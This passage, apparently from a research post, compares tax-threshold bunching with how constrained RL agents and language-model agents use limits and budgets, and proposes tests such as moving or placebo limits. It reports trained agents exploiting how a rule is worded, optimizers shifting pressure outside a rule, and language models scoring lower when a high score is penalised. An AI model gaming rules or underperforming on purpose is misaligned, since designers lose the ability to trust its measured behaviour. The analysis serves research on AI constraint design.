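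Researchers could also look for bunching within the running tasks. In Safety-Gymnasium, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it exceeds a set speed, no matter by how much, so each step has a notch at that speed. A robot that stays just below the set speed incurs no cost, and an allowance of 25 covers only 2.5 per cent of a 1,000-step episode. A strong optimizer should therefore run just under the set speed nearly all the time. Checking this would require the distribution of robots' speeds across steps, because final costs per episode don't show how fast they ran at each step.

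### Language models

All of this evidence comes from simulated robots, most of them trained under a single constraint. It does not settle how a language model would behave under a limit on harmful answers, or how an agent would use a budget of money, time or words.

The mixing argument also applies to chatbots. Suppose developers train a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its harm score, averaged over all its answers, at or below a limit, and the most helpful version would break that limit. Any version below the limit could become more helpful by answering a small share of requests as the most helpful version would, so the best permitted chatbot would be exactly at the limit. Its average could include a few very harmful answers among many harmless ones. The robots' results show that ordinary training may not reach the limit.

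A spending or length budget usually caps each task separately, so the theorem does not apply. But if using more of the budget always helps a little and any left over is worth nothing to the agent, the agent should still use all of it, for the same reason that the haulier fills the lorry.

Simulated taxpayers come closest to the setting economists study. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to play 100 workers with different skills and biographies. Each worker chose to work between 0 and 100 hours a week and earned their skill multiplied by their hours. In a separate role, the model set tax rates, in one version for the seven brackets of the American federal income tax. After a change in rates, the workers took about 120 rounds to settle on new hours.

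Karten and colleagues report the share of workers in each bracket, which cannot show whether incomes pile up at the bracket boundaries. With 100 workers, a spike would also be hard to see. In the earlier example of a kink at $50,000, the workers who bunched came from a range only about $1,700 wide. If 100 incomes were spread evenly over $100,000, fewer than two would fall in that range.

In one version of the simulation, workers who were dissatisfied with their taxes lost a fixed amount of utility. Workers playing entrepreneurs became dissatisfied above about 50 hours a week because they then faced higher marginal rates. Bunching just below a bracket could therefore come from this penalty as well as from the tax. The other version leaves the penalty out.

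Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar simulation in *TaxAgent*, with 50 households over 120 months. A language model again played each household and decided how willing the household was to work and to spend. The paper compares tax systems by equality, productivity, inflation and unemployment, and its main results do not show how many households were near each bracket boundary.

Simulations like these could avoid the main weakness of bunching studies. A researcher can run the same workers, with the same skills, under a single tax rate and observe the counterfactual distribution instead of estimating it. A spike would still be hard to interpret, because the designers ask the model to play a person with a job and opinions about tax. A simulated worker who keeps their income just below a bracket threshold might be optimizing or imitating what people do.

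Some language models score lower on a test when told that a high score brings a penalty. However, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that much research of this kind relies on anecdotes, lacks proper control conditions and has no clear theory of what it measures.

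## What carries over from people and firms to AI systems

In *What can LLMs tell us about the ETI?*, DeBacker and Ghenis repeated an experiment on the elasticity of taxable income with language models in place of human subjects, and the models bunched at the tax notches much as people had. Like the simulated workers of Karten and colleagues, these models may have been optimizing or only imitating people. Evidence about people supports a prediction about AI only if bunching has the same cause in both, which is optimization up to a limit.

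### What the mathematics settles

The arguments for the limit prediction apply to any optimizer, including an AI system. A program that earns by the tonne and may load at most 40 tonnes has the same best choice as the haulier, and the boundary theorem holds for any agent that meets its conditions. The prediction is still conditional. It describes what happens if the system maximizes something, controls the limited quantity, and would do better without the limit.

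Tax records are useful for testing whether the premises of that conditional are close enough to true for real agents, though the conditional itself can be established without them. Optimization does show up in the distribution of incomes, at some thresholds and for some people, even though people misread tax schedules, can't always choose their hours and have other things to think about. But at least half of the Pakistani taxpayers who could have gained by moving their income across a threshold stayed where they were.

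That mixture reflects what Pakistani taxpayers know and control, so it can't be used to estimate the mixture for an AI system. Researchers have to test the premises again on these systems. The experiments with simulated robots test them for one kind of system, and they are more useful evidence about AI systems than further tax studies would be.

Human data show behaviour under real rules, which a simulator lacks. The designers of a simulated task write the rule and count every breach. French labour inspectors and unions, by contrast, had to work with headcounts that employers declared themselves, and Japanese fuel-economy targets depended on a weight that carmakers could raise. An AI system that works for a company will face rules with gaps like these, since the gaps are in the rules and exist whether a person or a machine is optimizing.

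### Skill and control

Human bunching is sharper where people know the rule and control the quantity it measures. A capable AI agent may know a rule word for word, calculate the best response immediately and adjust without changing jobs, so it might bunch more sharply than taxpayers do. The South African tax data partly support this, because small businesses with a paid tax practitioner had narrower spikes at all three kinks.

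But the estimates by Anagol and colleagues show that precision and willingness to respond are separate, because professional help narrowed the spike without consistently making it bigger. At the middle kink, where the tax rate rises from 7 to 21 per cent, businesses with a practitioner landed closer to the kink but would not move as far to reach it. Their estimated elasticity was 0.26, compared with 0.50 for the others. At the lowest kink, businesses with a practitioner had the higher elasticity, and at the highest there was no detectable difference.

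Skill can also lead an optimizer away from the threshold. In *The AI Economist* (2020), simulated workers who earned income and paid tax over ten periods learned by trial and error to alternate between high and low incomes when tax rates were lower at the top. For example, if the rate is 30 per cent on the first 50 coins earned in a period and 10 per cent on the rest, a worker who earns 50 coins in each of two periods pays 30 coins in tax. Earning 100 coins in one period and nothing in the other reduces the tax to 20 coins.

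These workers learned from reward alone, so imitation of human taxpayers can't explain their behavior. It is good evidence that trained systems can exploit the way a rule is written. But counting incomes at the 50-coin threshold would not have detected this behavior, just as counting apartments does not detect a Jerusalem family that joins two small apartments. A more capable optimizer may find more of these workarounds, so bunching at a limit could increase with skill at first and later decrease.

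### Thresholds that attract nobody

Most kinks economists have examined show little or no bunching. South African wage earners bunched at only one of the five kinks in the personal income tax, and even self-employed people did not bunch at the top two. If people don't bunch at most thresholds, it isn't obvious why AI systems should bunch at theirs.

A tax kink raises the tax rate on further income but doesn't forbid earning it, so workers who earn past a kink are no evidence about a limit that rules options out. Bunching also depends on how hard it is to change the measured quantity. Kleven concluded in his review that bunching is very small or absent where people would have to change what they really earn, but can be large where they can evade or avoid the tax. For many AI agents, using 30 steps instead of 25 is easy, more like writing a different figure on a form than finding another job.

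Taxpayers can adjust when a threshold changes, but many constrained robots cannot adjust to a new limit after training, so engineers train a separate agent for each limit. Some newer agents avoid this problem. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) describes an agent that receives the limit as an input, so a user can change the limit without retraining.

The published cases may also overstate how often people bunch at thresholds, because a tall spike in incomes is easier to publish than a smooth line. Studies that examine a whole tax schedule are less exposed to this problem. Saez's study and Mortenson and Whitten's both looked across the American schedule and reported kinks with and without spikes, and most had none. Selective publication could not, however, produce a spike that moves when the government moves the threshold.

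### Systems that may not maximize anything

Taxpayers have fairly stable wishes. A trained neural network need not pursue any fixed objective, even if its developers used one to train it.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests how consistently language models choose. When a model must answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word), its answers follow a formula that economists use for human choices, so researchers can estimate its preferences from them. The models were coherent about the economic content of the options, which included investment portfolios. But swapping the labels or the order of two identical portfolios changed how much weight a model gave to each. Adding a dominated option, one clearly worse than another on offer, routinely changed the odds of a model choosing one original option over another. None of these changes would affect the choices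 of a system that maximized one fixed objective.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found larger departures in a bargaining game. Twelve models accepted or rejected offers of points, and the number of points earned by rejecting varied. Only one model set its threshold for rejecting offers at the level implied by the payoffs. Two others moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, and two moved them in the wrong direction. One model accepted every offer, including 10 points in each of 540 games where rejecting guaranteed 40.

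Another model had no threshold until the payoffs changed. It then rejected offers below the threshold typical of people, not the one the new payoffs implied. The paper calls this kind of threshold "a memorised boundary". The bunching that DeBacker and Ghenis found could also come from memorisation.

However, a system can end up at a limit without maximizing anything when it acts. Training methods push the average of the constrained quantity towards the limit, and the trained network can then simply repeat the habits that earned reward. A habit and a deliberate choice look the same from outside while the limit stays where it was in training. Moving the limit distinguishes them, because a habit stays at the old value.

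### How much room an optimizer leaves

Even a perfect optimizer will stop short of a limit if it can't control the outcome exactly. Suppose that reward rises by 1 point for each unit of cost, and that any outcome above 25 units brings a fixed penalty of 100 points. The optimizer chooses a target m, and the outcome varies around it according to a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average payoff is

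m − 100 × P(outcome above 25)

Raising the target by a small amount earns that much more reward but increases the chance of a breach. The best target is the one at which the two effects balance:

(100/σ) × φ((25 − m)/σ) = 1

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With σ = 2, the solution is m = 20.1, and the outcome exceeds 25 about 0.7 per cent of the time. Aiming one unit higher would earn 1 more point but add about 1.8 points to the expected penalty. Aiming one unit lower would lose 1 point and reduce the expected penalty by only about 0.6.

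With σ = 0.5, the best target is 23.5, and the buffer shrinks from 4.9 units to 1.5. Better control therefore brings the optimizer closer to the limit, and it also makes breaches rarer, at about 0.15 per cent. With σ = 2, raising the penalty from 100 points to 1,000 lowers the best target only from 20.1 to 18.5.

The calculation assumes that the optimizer can't reach a cost of about 120, where the extra reward would offset the penalty. It also assumes that the limit applies to each outcome separately. If the limit applies to the average instead, overshoots and undershoots cancel out, and the optimizer can aim at exactly 25.

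Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared these two kinds of limit in a task where a simulated car drives to goals among hazards. With a limit of 25 on average cost, the car's average cost was 24.4, and 36 per cent of episodes exceeded 25. When they instead penalized only the part of each episode's cost above 25, the average fell to 11.0 and 9 per cent of episodes exceeded 25, while reward fell only from 34.0 to 33.3. A car trained only for the limit of 25, rather than for a range of limits, had an average cost of 2.9 and a reward of 30.1, and fewer than 1 per cent of its episodes exceeded 25.

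A buffer can hide a response to a limit. Among optimizers with σ = 2, outcomes would centre on 20, so a researcher looking for a pile-up at exactly 25 would find almost nothing. If optimizers differed in how precisely they controlled their outcomes, their targets would differ too, and the outcomes would spread out below the limit without a clear peak.

### A test for bunching in AI systems

Bunching is a pattern across many different people or firms. A single AI system that incurs a cost of 25 under a limit of 25 provides only one observation, and it might have stopped there without the limit. Running a thousand copies on the same task does not help much, since identical copies tend to behave alike with or without a limit. The test needs variation from many tasks or many separate training runs.

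Suppose researchers first run an agent on 400 tasks without a limit. It spends between 5 and 45 steps on them, spread evenly so that about ten tasks end at each number of steps. The test then has four parts:

1. Impose a limit of 25 steps with a penalty for exceeding it, and record the number of steps in every task as well as the average. If the agent uses its full allowance whenever the limit binds, the 200 tasks that would have gone past 25 now end there.
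2. Move the limit to 15 and change nothing else. The spike should move to 15 and grow to 300 tasks.
3. Give the agent a placebo limit of 25, with the same wording but no penalty. An agent that responds only to penalties should spend what it spent without a limit.
4. Make the number of steps harder or easier for the agent to control. The distance between the spike and the limit should grow or shrink as in the buffer calculation.

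If the spike stays at 25 after the limit moves, that suggests a habit or a memorized number. This is a risk at 25 because it is the usual limit in safe reinforcement learning, so researchers should also try less familiar values such as 23. An agent that also stops at the placebo limit may be following instructions. That is welcome, but it isn't optimization against a penalty. Researchers should also vary the wording, because labels and word order affect language models' choices.

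A spike could also be weaker than the example predicts because tasks are indivisible. An agent that sees after five steps that a task needs 45 may sensibly give up, leaving 20 steps unused.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) have already carried out parts of this test in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained language models to complete requests by writing code over many turns, showing the model its total and remaining budget before each turn. They rewarded one version only for success, so its budget served as a placebo. That version spent about the same at every stated budget, but more on harder tasks.

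Model versions that lost reward for exceeding their budget generally used more steps and tokens when the budget was larger, especially on hard tasks. Their success within budget also improved at budgets they had not met in training, which memorizing a number cannot explain. But when the budget limited calls to outside software, the number of calls depended mostly on the difficulty of the task and changed little with the budget. The test requires more than average use that rises with the budget. It also needs the share of tasks that end just inside each budget, which would show whether tasks bunch there.

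It helps to know in advance where a limit will bind. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) describes an experiment in which a system chooses between controllers and must keep their average overshoot within a budget. The system would overshoot by about 2.0 centimetres without the budget and by 0.44 with the most cautious choices, so only budgets between these values are useful tests. Loosening the budget slightly improved the result more than fifty times as much at 0.5 centimetres as at 2. In one of the paper's tests, all three runs ended within 2 per cent of their budgets.

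When one agent has several limits, each can serve as a control for the others. Moghimi and Ávila Pires set separate limits on three costs in a harder version of the car task, where the car must also avoid vases. With all three limits at zero, the average cost was 2.7 from hazards and 1.7 from setting vases in motion. Raising only the hazard limit to 25 increased the hazard cost to 5.9, while the vase-motion cost was 1.5. Raising only the vase-motion limit increased the vase-motion cost to 5.2, while the hazard cost was 2.4. Each cost rose only when its own limit was raised, though neither came near 25, partly because the other limits stayed at zero.

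### When stopping at the limit does harm

An optimizer that stops at a well-chosen limit has done what its designers allowed. If a cost of 25 is acceptable, an agent that incurs 25 and earns more reward by doing so is better than one that stops at 15.

Bunching can be a sign of an efficient rule. *Tax Evasion, Efficiency, and Bunching in the Presence of Enforcement Notches* (Hungerman, 2021) analyses a government that can verify income up to some amount and tolerates evasion beyond it. The worker from the earlier tax model earns $51,070 under a 20 per cent tax and pays $10,214. If the government verifies only the first $40,000, the worker reports exactly that. Further earnings are untaxed, so the worker earns $54,000, the same as with no tax. The government can then raise the rate to about 25.5 per cent and collect the same $10,214 without discouraging any work, and the worker is about $300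 better off by the model's measure.

Hungerman's simulations show that notches with more bunching can produce higher welfare than notches with less, but the result depends on the kind of notch. Hungerman cites Lockwood, who concludes that bunching lowers welfare when the notch comes from tax rates instead of enforcement.

Better control can increase harm when the limit is set too high. Suppose that, in the earlier buffer calculation, damage begins at 22 although the designers set the limit at 25. The optimizer with a standard deviation of 2 aims at 20.1 and exceeds 22 about 17 per cent of the time. The optimizer with a standard deviation of 0.5 aims at 23.5 and exceeds 22 more than 99 per cent of the time, even though both almost always stay within the limit. Designers who chose the limit by watching systems with poorer control would have relied, perhaps without noticing, on a margin that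 disappears as control improves.

A similar problem can arise across a population of machines. A regulator may allow each of 1,000 machines to emit up to 25 units of a pollutant because most emit about 10, for a total of about 10,000. If every machine learns to use its full allowance, the total rises to 25,000 without any machine breaking the rule.

Harm also arises when the optimizer can change the measure without changing what it stands for, or can shift the pressure to something the rule doesn't cover. French firms that declared 49 employees did the first, and the weight that Japanese carmakers added to their cars was itself dangerous.

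Displacement isn't always bad, though. When Lamb and colleagues limited their agents to 10 steps, several versions made about 1.9 software calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with 32 steps. The version without a penalty made about one call per step. The agents packed more work into each step because the rule applied to steps, much as some French firms employed fewer part-timers and gave them longer hours. The researchers' instructions had recommended batching calls, so in this case the designers wanted the displacement.

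### Replacing a notch with a slope

Designers could replace the fixed penalty for a breach with one that grows with the size of the breach. When Pakistan made a similar change to its tax on wage earners, the old spikes in the income distribution almost disappeared. A penalty that grows with the breach also changes how often an optimizer with imperfect control commits one.

Suppose the penalty is 5 points for each unit above 25, instead of 100 points for any breach. Raising the target by one unit earns 1 point but adds 5 points to the penalty when the outcome is above 25. The optimizer therefore raises its target until the outcome exceeds 25 one time in five. The table compares the best targets under the two penalties.

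| Standard deviation of outcome | Best target, fixed penalty of 100 | Chance of a breach | Best target, 5 points per unit above 25 | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.8 | 2.1% | 20.8 | 20% |
| 2 | 20.1 | 0.7% | 23.3 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 23.5 | 0.15% | 24.6 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 24.7 | 0.03% | 24.9 | 20% |

Under a per-unit penalty, better control makes breaches smaller but no less frequent. At 2 points per unit, the optimizer would aim for exactly 25 and exceed it half the time.

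Unlike a fixed penalty, a penalty that grows with the overspend still gives an agent a reason to hold back after a breach. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, however, agents that overspent under a fixed penalty did so by comparatively little, perhaps because an agent that aims to finish within its budget is usually close to done when it runs over.

In the same experiments, Lamb and colleagues compared penalties for overspending. At each budget, they measured how far each version fell short of the best one in the share of tasks solved within budget. A penalty that rose in proportion to overspending did worst, with an average shortfall of 14.0 percentage points. An agent that succeeded slightly over budget still earned almost full reward under that penalty. The average shortfall was 6.0 points with a fixed negative reward for any overspending and 3.3 points when an overspent success earned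 nothing. Combining a fixed penalty, adjusted during training, with one that rose with overspending did best, at 2.9 points. The fixed negative reward generally kept agents within budget most often, but Lamb and colleagues suggest that it may have made them hesitant near the limit, so they missed some successes.

Designers could also remove the corner at 25 and let the penalty rise smoothly from zero. Agents would then stop at different points depending on what each gained from another unit, so no spike would form, just as American carmakers have no reason to cluster at particular vehicle footprints. The agents would still continue until the added penalty outweighed the gain, but researchers could no longer detect this by counting how many stopped at each point.
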